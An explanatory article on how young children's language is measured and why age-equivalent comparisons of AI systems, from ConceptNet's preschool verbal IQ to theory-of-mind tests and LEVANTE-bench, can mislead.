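# AI language ability compared with a young child's: what the tests show and what they do not predict

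## What does a young child know of language, and how is it measured?

People have long described what artificial intelligence (AI) can do by comparing its command of language with a young child's. Today the comparison is with language models, which are programs that learn to predict text piece by piece and can then write, answer questions and hold a conversation. Journalists use the comparison to convey how good such a program is. Psychologists use it to test theories of how children learn to talk, and engineers want to know why a child can learn from so much less language than a model does. All of them need to measure the child's language as well as the machine's, and the child's is hard to measure because a two-year-old can't take a written exam.

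### From first words to stories

Two American organisations publish lists of what parents can expect at each age. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, has checklists that begin with *Your baby at 2 months* (2025) and end at age 5. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), the professional body for speech therapists and audiologists, publishes *Developmental Milestones*, which covers the same ages for speakers of American English.

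At 1 year a child typically says a word or two, such as "mama" or "hi", waves goodbye, and pauses when someone says no. By 2 she puts words together ("more milk"), points to the bear in a picture book when a parent asks where it is, and, on ASHA's list, follows a two-step instruction. A 3-year-old asks who, what, where and why, adds "-ing" and "-ed" to verbs, and can keep a conversation going for at least two exchanges, though people outside the family may still struggle to understand her. A 5-year-old can keep one going for more than three exchanges, tell a story with at least two events, and answer simple questions about a book just read aloud to her. Her sentences are grammatical and growing longer, and ASHA's *Communication milestones 4 to 5 years* also lists words for place and time ("behind", "tomorrow") and at least one irregular plural, such as "feet".

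The lists differ in places. ASHA lists 50 words at age 2, while the CDC lists them at 30 months. The CDC's entries describe what at least 75% of children do by a given age. As the economist Oster explains to parents in *How Many Words Should Kids Say?*, they mark levels of concern, not averages. A machine that did everything on the age-3 list would have shown only what the slower talkers among 3-year-olds can do.

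Healthy children of the same age differ widely in vocabulary. *Individual Differences and Their Implications for Theories of Language Development* (Bates, Dale and Thal, 1995) reports on 1,803 American children whose parents filled in a word checklist. At 12 months the median child said 6 words. At 16 months the median child understood 169 words and said 40, but the top tenth said at least 154 and the bottom tenth said none. At 24 months the mean was 312 words, and roughly the middle 80% of children ranged from 89 to 534, a sixfold difference. *Variability in Language Acquisition*, from the University of Washington's Institute for Learning & Brain Sciences, shows the same spread by age: some children reach 200 words at about 18 months, the middle child at 21 and a child in the slowest tenth at 28. An age-equivalent score (the age at which the average child gets a given result) reduces this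 variation to a single number.

### Four ways to measure a child

The checklist behind those counts comes from the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories, or CDIs, the most widely used parent report of early language. Marchman and Dale (2023), in *The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories*, describe the two main forms. Parents of children aged 8 to 18 months mark each listed word that their child understands, or both understands and says. Parents of children aged 16 to 30 months mark only the words their child says, because by then the child understands too many to track. These parents also answer questions about grammar, such as whether "Kitty sleeping" or "Kitty is sleeping" sounds more like their child.

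The vocabulary lists parents fill in require nothing of the child, and parents have heard her in far more situations than a researcher has. Bates and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 to 0.80 between the lists and laboratory measures. But parents have trouble separating words a child echoes from words she uses on her own, and some are too quick to say she understands a word. The toddler form has only 680 words, and the average child of 30 months already says 534 of them, so the method cannot give a total for a child of 3 or 5. The older figures are probably somewhat high, because they came from a sample with too many well-educated families. Marchman and Dale report new norms (the distribution of scores at each age, which testers compare a child's score with) from more than 6,500 children, weighted to match the US population, and these are generally lower.

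In a picture-matching test, an examiner works directly with the child, saying a word and asking the child to point to the matching picture, usually from a set of four. In versions for grammar, the examiner reads a sentence such as "the dog is chasing the cat", and one of the wrong pictures shows the cat chasing the dog. The child has to listen, look at all the pictures and choose, but doesn't have to speak, so the method suits shy children and those who understand much more than they say. It works best for words that can be drawn. With four pictures, a child who guesses will be right about a quarter of the time, and one who has only a vague idea of a word may still know enough to rule out the three wrong pictures.

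Recording everyday speech is the easiest method for the child, who only has to talk as she normally would. Researchers record hours of conversation at home and transcribe it. Under a rule the psychologist Roger Brown proposed in 1973, they find every place where adult English requires a certain form, such as the plural ending in "two shoes", and count how often the child supplies it. She counts as having acquired the form once she supplies it in 90% of those places, so a child who adds the plural ending in 46 of 50 (92%) passes. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, call this the gold standard of the field.

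Critics of this measure object that a child might score 90% by repeating phrases she has stored whole, without knowing a rule. One piece of evidence is that, of all the nouns a young child uses with "a" or "the", she typically uses only 20 to 40% with both. This is a smaller share than her parents', as if she had memorised "the bathroom" and "a bath" as units. The linguist Charles Yang pointed out that even a speaker who combines words freely will show a low share, because most nouns come up only a few times in any recording and most are used mainly with one of the two words for everyday reasons. For 12 English children between 2 and 3, his formula predicts 24.2% for such a speaker, and the children's figure was 25.1%, a statistically insignificant difference. Some toddlers even score higher than a standard collection of printed American prose, which was presumably written by people who knew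 the grammar. The objection therefore fails for "a" and "the", but the formula covers only choices between two interchangeable words.

Another way to rule out memory is to test children on words they cannot have heard. Berko did this with picture cards in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958). The experimenter pointed to a bird-like creature, told the child that it was a wug, pointed to a picture of two of them, and left the child to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Other cards showed a man who knew how to "rick" and had done so yesterday, or a man who was "zibbing". A child who says "wugs" has a rule, because she cannot have memorized the word. But to show it, she also has to sit with a stranger, accept a new word at first hearing, remember it and change it on request.

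### When does a child know the plural?

The age at which children seem to know the plural rule depends heavily on how it is measured. Vázquez Martínez and Yang note that children have learned the rule by age 2 according to Brown's count of everyday speech, but that only first-graders answer reliably on the wug test. They attribute the gap to the demands of learning and using a new word in a laboratory.

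Berko tested preschoolers aged 4 and 5 and first-graders aged five and a half to 7. The share who gave "wugs" as the plural of the invented word "wug" rose from 76% among the preschoolers to 97% among the first-graders. But the English plural can be an "s" sound as in "cats", a "z" sound as in "dogs", or an extra syllable as in "glasses", and both groups did badly on invented words that need the extra syllable. Only 28% of the preschoolers and 39% of the first-graders turned "tass" into "tasses", and for "niz" the figures were 14% and 33%. Most of those who failed confidently repeated the invented word unchanged, as in "two tass". Yet 91% of all the children could say "glasses". So first-graders reliably form the plural of invented words that take a plain "s" or "z", but for the extra syllable they seem to know particular words without extending the pattern.

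Some tests with invented words find evidence of the plural rule earlier. In *Children's Expressive and Receptive Knowledge of the English Regular Plural*, Meylan, Levy and Bergelson tested 52 children between 24 and 36 months, using familiar and invented nouns that take the easier plural endings. In a storybook task, the children gave strong evidence of using the plural productively, and more so with age. When the researchers tracked the same children's eyes to test comprehension, they found no evidence that the children knew the plural. This probably does not mean that the children could say something they did not understand, because a toddler's gaze is a noisy signal, and failing to find knowledge in it is weaker evidence than finding knowledge in speech.

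In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Tests record only performance, so the tester has to infer competence and can underestimate or overestimate it, in machines as well as in children. For example, a tired or puzzled child knows more than she shows, and a child who has memorised stock phrases may know less than she seems to.

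### How a language model learns, and how to test one

Engineers train a language model on a very large body of text, which they first cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the program predicts the next token from those before it by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The cat sat on the", it might give "mat" 12%, "floor" 9% and "parliament" almost nothing. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens is called pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Companies usually follow it with further training on instructions, good answers and people's ratings, after which the model responds to a question instead of continuing the text.

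The obvious way to test such a program is to type a sentence and ask whether it is good English, or to set a comprehension question and mark the reply. Most people use models by asking them things, and this is the natural way to find out what a model will do for its users. As a test of grammar, it has a weakness much like the wug test's. The model must also understand the instruction and put its answer in the right form, and it may lean towards "yes" whatever the sentence.

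A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can skip the question. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × ... × P(wₙ | w₁ ... wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, w₂ the second, and the upright bar stands for "given". The researcher computes this for two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of them acceptable. Linguists call the two a minimal pair. Take:

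- The keys to the cabinet are on the table.
- The keys to the cabinet is on the table.

The verb has to agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is "cabinet", so a program that looked only at neighbouring words would choose "is". The two sentences are identical up to the verb, so that part of the product cancels out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.05, and gives "on the table" 0.02 after either verb. The remaining parts are then 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006 and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The model gives the acceptable sentence six times the probability of the other, so it is marked correct. Over some hundreds of such pairs, guessing would score about 50%.

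The pair has to be minimal because probability depends on more than grammar. A rare word or a strange idea makes a grammatical sentence less probable, so researchers can attribute a difference in probability to grammar only when everything else is equal. Vázquez Martínez and Yang cite evidence that probabilities may be a more reliable guide to a model's linguistic knowledge than its answers to questions, even for models further trained to follow instructions. In Chomsky's terms, the probabilities get closer to competence. But they are still a measurement, and a model may assign the right sentence a higher probability because that sentence was in its training data.

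Minimal pairs are also hard to use for comparing models with young children, who cannot reliably say whether a sentence is grammatical and so have no score to compare with the model's. Vázquez Martínez and Yang instead start with something children do well, which is using "a" and "the" in conversation. They take transcripts of children talking with their mothers, remove the "a" or "the" from something the child said, and compute which of the two the model would put there, given the whole conversation so far. They can then compare the model's choice with the child's in the same context.

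The children's choice between "a" and "the" also shows the difference between formal competence, which is command of a language's words and grammar, and functional competence, which is the ability to do things with language in the world, such as referring, reasoning and cooperating. In one transcript, a mother offers to make a gate and her child replies, "Found a gate." "Found the gate" would have been just as grammatical, but his mother would have wondered which gate he meant. The child needs formal competence to know that both words can go before "gate", and functional competence to pick the one that lets his listener follow. When adults reuse a noun that the other speaker has just used, they switch between "a" and "the" 21.5% of the time, and the 12 English children switched 22.6% of the time. On this small point, at least, children between 2 and 3 resemble adults in function as well as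 form. But functional competence covers far more than articles, and a good score on minimal pairs is not evidence of it.

### Level, efficiency and future ability

Any of these tests, given to a child or a machine, measures how well the learner now uses language on that task. The score alone does not show how efficiently the learner reached that level. Two children may both say 300 words at 24 months although one has heard twice as much talk as the other. To compare their efficiency, a researcher must also know how much each has heard. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) makes that comparison between children and models, starting from the fact that children learn from many orders of magnitude less language. A model can thus score far higher than a child even if it learned far less efficiently.

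A child's early language score only loosely predicts later ability. In the sample that Bates and colleagues describe, a child's score accounted for a further 17 to 31% of the variation in scores about six months later, after the researchers had allowed for age, sex and family background. Over longer periods, opinions differ. Frank cites work in which early vocabulary predicts later success at school, while Oster tells parents that the exact pace of early milestones has relatively little predictive power. Still, forecasts about a child can draw on the many children who have already grown up. A two-year-old with 90 words will very probably be telling stories at 5, because most such children do. By contrast, developers replace a language model with another, often larger and trained on different text by different methods, and they have no table of norms for predicting what the replacement will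 be able to do.

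## What does it mean to say that a machine has the language of a four-year-old?

No test norms exist for machines, so researchers who want to give a machine an age have to use children's norms. Such comparisons began long before language models. In the 1960s, T. G. Evans wrote a program that solved visual puzzles from an intelligence test about as well as American high-school students, and in 2008 the roboticist Rodney Brooks listed the language of a 4-year-old among the challenges facing AI. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues mention both in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System’s Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*. In their own study, first reported in 2013 and published in full in 2015, they gave a machine an IQ test that psychologists give to preschoolers.

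### A preschool test for a database of facts

ConceptNet 4, the system tested, was a database of everyday facts that volunteers had contributed over the web. Each fact joined two concepts by a relation, as in "a fawn is a deer". The database used about twenty relations, such as "causes", "is used for" and "is located at". A companion program, AnalogySpace, compressed the facts mathematically and ranked possible answers to a query.

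The test was the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence (WPPSI-III), which is for children aged 4 to 7. A psychologist asks the questions aloud and the child answers in her own words. The publisher keeps the questions secret, so the researchers give made-up examples in the same style, such as "Why do people shake hands?"

ConceptNet could not take a question like that directly, so the researchers wrote just under 500 lines of code to translate. Given "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?", the code removed "why" and restricted the answer to seven relations that can express a reason, such as "causes" and "is used for". ConceptNet's own language tools broke the rest into concepts, and the code kept "put sunscreen" and "summer". AnalogySpace then returned the best-matching fact, that sunscreen is used for "box". "Why do we shower?" got a better answer, "causes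 become clean".

The score depended on this translation as well as on the database. The researchers were pleased when the system answered "blue" to a question about the colour of the sky, but then found that it gave the same answer to almost every question about colour. They wrote a special routine to prevent this. When asked what a saw is for, the system answered that an eye is used to see, because the language tools had treated "saw" as a form of the verb "see".

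The table gives the results as scaled scores. The average child of exactly 4 gets 10 on each part, and about two-thirds of children that age score between 7 and 13. The scores in the last column are based on the best of the system's top five answers to each question.

| Part of the test | What the child does | Score, first answer | Score, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | says what a word means | 13 | 14 |
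| Similarities | says what two things have in common | 13 | 19 |
| Information | states a fact, such as where to find a penguin | 10 | 11 |
| Word Reasoning | guesses a thing from clues | 7 | 7 |
| Comprehension | explains why people do something | 7 | 7 |

The standard verbal IQ combines Vocabulary, Information and Word Reasoning. ConceptNet's total of 30 on these is average for a 4-year-old, an IQ of 100. The same answers give an IQ of 88 compared with 5-year-olds and 72 compared with 7-year-olds. The result also depends on which three parts of the test go into the total. With its three best, the system was at the 79th percentile of 4-year-olds, and with its three worst, the 21st. Even a minor update to ConceptNet changed its score on Similarities from 19 to 13. The researchers had begun with the older release, which was about 5% smaller.

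ConceptNet's mistakes were unlike a child's. When the system was told that an animal has a mane if it is male, that it lives in Africa and that it is a big yellowish-brown cat, its five best guesses were, in order, dog, farm, creature, home and cat. The 2013 reports were titled *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*, but in the full paper Ohlsson and colleagues argue that the large differences between its scores on different parts of the test, along with common sense, count strongly against crediting ConceptNet with a 4-year-old's verbal abilities.

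### How a score becomes an age

The American norms for the WPPSI-III come from about 1,700 children. Psychologists usually use norms like these to compare a child's score with those of other children her age. IQ scores make this comparison on a scale where the average for each age is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. To get an age-equivalent score, psychologists instead look up the age for which the child's raw score is typical.

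Looking up an IQ score requires the test-taker's age, which a machine does not have in the relevant sense, so Ohlsson and colleagues scored ConceptNet as if it were 4, 5, 6 and 7 years old in turn. At an assumed age of 4, its IQ was 100. This amounts to an age-equivalent score found by trial. Saying that ConceptNet performed like a 4-year-old therefore means only that its total on three sets of questions matched the average total of 4-year-olds.

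Two test-takers can get the same total score with very different abilities. For example, suppose a test has two parts, each marked out of 40 (all numbers in this example are invented).

| | Vocabulary | Comprehension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at age 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Average at age 3 | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| Average at age 4 | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Average at age 5 | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Average at age 6 | 29 | 27 | 56 |
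| Average at age 7 | 33 | 31 | 64 |
| A machine | 33 | 3 | 36 |

The machine's total of 36 gives it a language age of exactly four, but it has the vocabulary of a 7-year-old and understands less than the average 2-year-old. If 4-year-olds' scores on each part have a standard deviation of 4, the machine is 3.25 standard deviations above their average in vocabulary and 3.25 below it in comprehension. If the two abilities were unrelated, about one 4-year-old in three million would score at least that high in vocabulary and that low in comprehension. Since children who know more words also tend to understand more, such children would be even rarer.

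A language age of four would mislead anyone who relied on it. A parent would expect the machine to follow a bedtime story, which it could not do, and would not expect it to know half the words it knows. If its developers taught it enough words to get full marks in vocabulary, its total would rise to 43 and its language age to about four years and eight months, although it understood no more than before.

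For a child, the total is a fair summary, because vocabulary, memory, attention and knowledge of the world all grow as she gets older. Someone who hears that a girl talks like a 4-year-old can guess how she did on each part of the test and whether she can do things nobody tested, such as play a simple board game. These guesses depend on abilities rising together, which a machine's abilities don't have to do. ConceptNet's profile was much less lopsided than the invented one, and a real child could well score 13 in Vocabulary and 7 in Comprehension. But ConceptNet offered "farm" as an animal, which a real child with those scores would not have done.

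### One model, ages from 3 to 21

By the early 2020s, language models had replaced hand-built databases in most work of this kind, and they could accept test questions as written. In *HumBEL*, Sicilia, Gates and Alikhani (2024) gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 parts of the CELF-5, an exam that speech-language pathologists use with people aged 5 to 21. One version was InstructGPT, which continues a piece of text, and the other was the early ChatGPT. A licensed speech-language pathologist evaluated the answers.

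The researchers conclude that the two versions of GPT-3.5 they tested, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, resemble people aged 6 to 15 on tasks that need inference and beat a typical 21-year-old at memorisation. In the task that needed the most inference, the person hears three or four words and picks the two that go together best. Under the exam's rules, InstructGPT's best result matched that of a child just under 6, and ChatGPT's matched that of a 14-year-old. Given words like "car", "water", "stroller" and "boat", InstructGPT chose the car and the boat because both are transport, and missed that a boat goes in water. Yet it could repeat sentences at the level of an adult of 21 or more. Both versions scored below 50% on a checklist of social language skills, which is below the level of a 3-year-old. The checklist is partly unfair to them because it includes gestures and starting a conversation, which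 a program that only answers typed text cannot do. Without those items, InstructGPT scored 48% and ChatGPT 60%, still far from normal for people of any age.

The ages also depended on details of the procedure. The examiner is supposed to end the word-pair task after four wrong answers in a row, because the questions get harder and a child who has failed four will probably fail the rest. But InstructGPT missed easy pairs such as "shirt" and "jacket" and later answered hard ones such as "copious" and "teem" correctly. The researchers therefore scored it both with and without the stopping rule, and asked the questions in three formats.

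| Format of the question | Word pairs, with stopping rule | Word pairs, all questions | Making up sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exam's own wording | 3%: age 3 years 2 months | 50%: 7 years 5 months | 94%: over 21 years |
| Labelled as an instruction to a student | 28%: 5 years 3 months | 50%: 7 years 5 months | 85%: 12 years 7 months |
| A sentence to complete | 35%: 5 years 11 months | 60%: 8 years 10 months | 90%: 15 years 1 month |

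With the exam's own wording, dropping the stopping rule more than doubles the model's age on word pairs. In the last column, a small difference in marks corresponds to many years because older children improve slowly at making up sentences. Going from 85% to 90% adds two and a half years, and going on to 94% adds at least six more. Age-equivalent scores have this weakness for people too. Sicilia and colleagues do not claim that their method gives a model an intellectual age. They note that speech-language pathologists more commonly use percentile ranks, which show where a person stands among others of the same age.

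### Why use children's tests at all?

Children's tests have advantages that few tests written by computer scientists share. Specialists chose the questions and tried them on large samples of children, and there are written rules for marking the answers. Ohlsson and colleagues point out that very few tests have norms this thorough for young children. The results are also easy to understand because most people have met a 4-year-old, while almost nobody knows what 61% on a technical benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) would mean.

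Such tests can also expose weaknesses, because the parts cover different skills. ConceptNet's low marks in Comprehension and Word Reasoning showed its testers that it had trouble answering "why" questions and combining several clues. The pathologist's notes on GPT-3.5 showed trouble with what things are for and with opposites. Merging the scores for the separate parts into one age hides this information. A tester who reports each part separately loses only the single age and keeps the good questions and the norms.

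### Stories about mistaken beliefs

The most disputed age given to a language model is for understanding other minds. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think, know and want "theory of mind", and they often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the listener has to say what Sam believes is inside. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and goes out, Mark moves the cat to a box, and the listener has to say where John will look for it. Children begin to answer such questions correctly at about age 4.

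Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested a series of models on 40 of these tasks. A GPT-3 model from 2020 solved about 40% of them, like children of three and a half. Its successor davinci-003, from November 2022, solved 90%, like children of seven, and GPT-4 solved 95%. Kosinski suggested that an ability like theory of mind might have emerged by itself as the models got better at language.

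Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed details in two of the stories that anyone who understands beliefs would notice. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believes it holds chocolate. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, 97% when a friend she trusts had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the other story, when asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model answered "in the basket", although Mark himself had moved it to the box.

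Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its score doesn't show that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply, because it has more probably memorised a table. Similarly, a model that has read many stories about mistaken people may have learned to answer that the person is mistaken.

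Kosinski rewrote the stories and added controls against this explanation for the final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. Each task now had eight scenarios: a story with a false belief, three nearly identical ones in which the person's belief is true (because Sam looks inside, for instance), and all four again with the popcorn and the chocolate exchanged. A model solved a task only if it correctly answered both questions about every scenario, 16 in all. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski matched with 6-year-olds. He had earlier matched davinci-003 with 7-year-olds, but its score fell from 90% to 60% when he rewrote the stories and to 20%, below the average 3-year-old's, when he added the true-belief scenarios.

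Both ages come from comparing models and children who were scored differently. Kosinski says his scoring was stricter than is usual in studies of people. A model had to get 16 answers right in a row to solve a task, while the children's averages came from a review of 178 earlier studies that did not require this. A model that answered each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, of his tasks. The revised scores may therefore well understate the models' ability relative to the children's. They are still better evidence about the models than the original scores, because a program that always assumes people are mistaken can no longer pass.

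He replied to Ullman that a few failures on variants of two stories out of 40 cannot show how often a model fails, let alone that it lacks an ability. He added that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. Poor children once missed a question on an intelligence test because they didn't know what a regatta was, and davinci-003 may not have understood what "transparent" means.

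*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues) tested this explanation by adding a few words at a time to the stories with transparent containers. Without the added words, GPT-4 got about 20% right. Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, nor did adding that anyone can see inside. Adding that the character looks at the container raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she recognises what is inside raised it to 90%. Adding instead that she recognises what the label says raised it only to 27%. So the model was failing to infer that someone who looks at popcorn knows it is popcorn, and the word "transparent" was probably not the obstacle. This supports Kosinski, because GPT-4 could reason about the character's belief once it was given that step. It also supports Ullman, because the step is arguably part of understanding other people.

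### Same answers, different methods

Ullman returned to the dispute in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), which argues that the two sides were asking different questions. Those who credit models with theory of mind mostly mean that the models give the answers people give, while those who deny it mean that the models don't reach those answers the way people do, so both can be right. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would then pass a well-known test in which an animal with a dot on its forehead looks in a mirror and reaches for the dot, but nobody would conclude that the robot recognises itself.

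Hu and colleagues also criticise the altered stories, including Ullman's. A company can train its next model on published failures, and the model will then pass without reasoning any better. Harder stories also test other things more, such as memory and knowledge of materials. Hu and colleagues point to an experiment in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024), where people also did worse on altered stories, though the models did worse still. The same project gave a broad set of tests to 1,907 people. GPT-4 equalled or beat them on false beliefs and indirect requests but was poor at spotting tactless remarks, apparently because it tended not to commit to a conclusion.

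*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the method models use. The researchers examined attention heads in two openly available models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. An attention head is a small component that carries information from earlier text to the point where the model is predicting. The researchers wrote pairs of stories that differed in whether a character sees an object being moved. They copied one head's output from the first story into the second and measured how far the model's answer shifted. Some heads responded to whether the character's belief still matched the facts. Largely the same heads played this role for a photograph that had gone out of date, and for computer code in which one variable keeps an old copy of a list. Output copied from the photograph stories changed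 answers about beliefs slightly more than output copied from the belief stories.

People seem to do it differently, since one region of the human brain responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have machinery specific to beliefs. But for these two models, passing the false-belief test is largely a sign that they can keep track of outdated information in general. That ability is useful, but it is no reason to expect the models to have the rest of a 6-year-old's social understanding.

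### Recent models

Newer models do far better on false-belief tests. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was nearly perfect, giving about 100% probability to the container where the character would wrongly look and none to the one that held the object. GPT-4o and its smaller version did much worse.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new stories on Ullman's principles, so that no model could have met them in training. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which work through a problem step by step before answering. Claude got full marks on ten stories and none on the other four, in which the character comes back into the room and can see at once where the object is. The others failed nearly all of those four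 too. In one, Claude's reasoning described the story as a classic false-belief task and sent the character to the old place. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Claude also did worse on several of the other stories. de Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the models more reliable at finding answers already within their reach. These models were already on the market in 2025, and newer ones may no longer make the same mistakes.

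Models are already being compared with adults in games where a player has to outguess an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play against computer opponents that adapt to the player's moves. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5's earnings as the employee were similar to those of 67 human players. At rock-paper-scissors, it did better than a separate group of 184 people.

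On other tests, though, recent models still perform like children. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave two psychology tasks to nine leading vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In the first task, the player follows instructions from someone who cannot see all the objects, and children tend to pick an object hidden from that person. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models made this mistake on 78% of trials. In the second, viewers describe animated triangles whose movements suggest intentions, such as coaxing or teasing. The models mentioned intentions so rarely that they were closer to the average for autistic adults than to the average for other adults. The model that did best on the second task performed like a child on the first, and the one that performed like an adult on the first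 was closer to the autistic average on the second.

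## How do current models do on tasks that young children manage?

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models with children so far. It compares the answers of 22 vision-language models with those of 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six tasks that psychologists designed for children. The children's answers come from the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), an international project that publishes its tests and results for other researchers to use. Researchers tested 1,020 of the children at school in Colombia, 188 in a laboratory in Canada and 339 at home in Germany.

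Nineteen of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They range from 256 million to 38 billion parameters. The other three are commercial: OpenAI's GPT 5.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies have since released stronger models.

| Task | What the child or model does | Right by guessing | How the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | matches a word to one of four pictures | 25% | well |
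| Sentence understanding | matches a sentence to one of four pictures | 25% | well |
| Mathematics | answers questions on numbers, arithmetic and fractions | 25% | well; GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got everything right on the questions kept for analysis |
| Theory of mind | says what someone in a story believes or feels | 25 to 50% | better with size |
| Matrix reasoning | finds the missing picture in a 3 × 3 pattern | 25% | poorly, including the commercial models |
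| Mental rotation | tells a rotated shape from its mirror image | 50% | about as well as guessing |

### Three ways to compare a model with a child

Accuracy is the simplest comparison, but the children did not all answer the same questions. To avoid boring or frustrating them, the testing program gives harder questions to a child who is doing well and easier ones to a child who isn't. Tan and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that estimates an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question. In its basic form, the chance of a correct answer is:

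P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a child one unit above it has a 73% chance. The full model also allows for lucky guesses. With these estimates, the researchers can work out how each child would probably have done on the questions she never saw, and so compare children and models on the whole test.

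They also compare what is hard for models and for children, since equal totals can come from very different abilities. They correlate the scores of models and children across the six tasks, and then across the questions within each task.

The most detailed comparison looks at wrong answers. Suppose 60% of children pick the right picture for "the dog is chasing the cat", 30% pick the cat chasing the dog, and 5% pick each of the other two (these numbers are invented). A model that is also right 60% of the time, but makes most of its mistakes on a picture of a sleeping horse, has the children's accuracy without their confusion about who is chasing whom. To detect this, the researchers put each question to each model at least ten times, shuffling the options, and calculated:

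D = Σ d × log(d / m)

Here d is the share of children who chose an option, m is the share of the model's answers that went to it, and the sum runs over all options. If the model's choices match the children's exactly, D is 0. If the model swaps the 30% and one of the 5% shares, D is about 0.45. D measures likeness to children, so a model that is always right gets a poor result wherever children often go wrong.

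### Good with words, poor with shapes

Larger models were generally more accurate, and the strong results for vocabulary and sentences give little reason to think that language limits these models. On mental rotation, however, no model did clearly better than guessing, and in separate trials with smaller models, no change of instructions reliably helped. Three models trained specially for spatial reasoning scored 59%, but a program could get the same score by favouring one answer position regardless of the shapes.

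The models' weakness in mental rotation almost certainly lies in vision, because the instructions are simple and the models could follow much more complicated sentences about other pictures. Tan and colleagues point to specialised image-processing networks that rotate shapes very successfully, so not all machine vision has this difficulty. Failures in matrix reasoning are harder to diagnose, because a model has to see the shapes correctly and also find the rule that connects them. A tester could separate the two by describing the shapes in words and seeing whether the score rises. The commercial models were also limited to 2,048 tokens per answer, which may have cut short their reasoning on the hardest patterns.

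The tasks that were hard for children were generally also hard for the models, and this match was closer for the larger models. But even the commercial models' results matched the children's less closely than the results from two random halves of the children matched each other, mainly because the models scored high in vocabulary and very low in mental rotation. With only six tasks, two such exceptions make a large difference.

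Within tasks, the agreement was weaker. Relative to each group's average in mathematics, children did better than models at addition and finding a missing number, and much worse at multiplication and fractions. The hardest mathematics questions for the models required counting things in a picture, which again suggests a problem with seeing. In mental rotation, flat shapes were easier than solid ones for children but harder for the models. In the stories about other people's minds, children found some types of question harder than others, while the models did about equally well on questions about facts, feelings and false beliefs.

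The models' wrong answers are the best evidence that they resemble children. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models tended to make the mistakes of less able children, who were often younger, and the larger models matched more able children. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model. But the small and large models are separate, fully trained models, so this does not show that a single model passes through childlike stages as it learns. Researchers would need copies of a model saved during training to test that, and Tan and colleagues know of no major family of vision-language models whose developers have released such copies.

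Two features of the study limit what the high scores show. The questions are on a public website, so some may have been in the models' training data. Tan and colleagues do not consider this critical because they are mainly interested in patterns of difficulty and error, but it matters for judging how good a model's vocabulary is. The main results also use the English questions, although two-thirds of the children were in Colombia. When the researchers repeated the tests in German and Spanish, the results were broadly similar, but many models had lower vocabulary scores.

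### How instructions change a score

Before the main study, Tan and colleagues tested different instructions on several smaller models. One of these, Qwen 0.8B (800 million parameters), chose the right picture for 71.8% of the vocabulary words with plain instructions. Its score fell to 48.2% when they told it to reason step by step, and rose to 84.1% when they combined several aids, including a clearer layout and a warning about misleading pictures.

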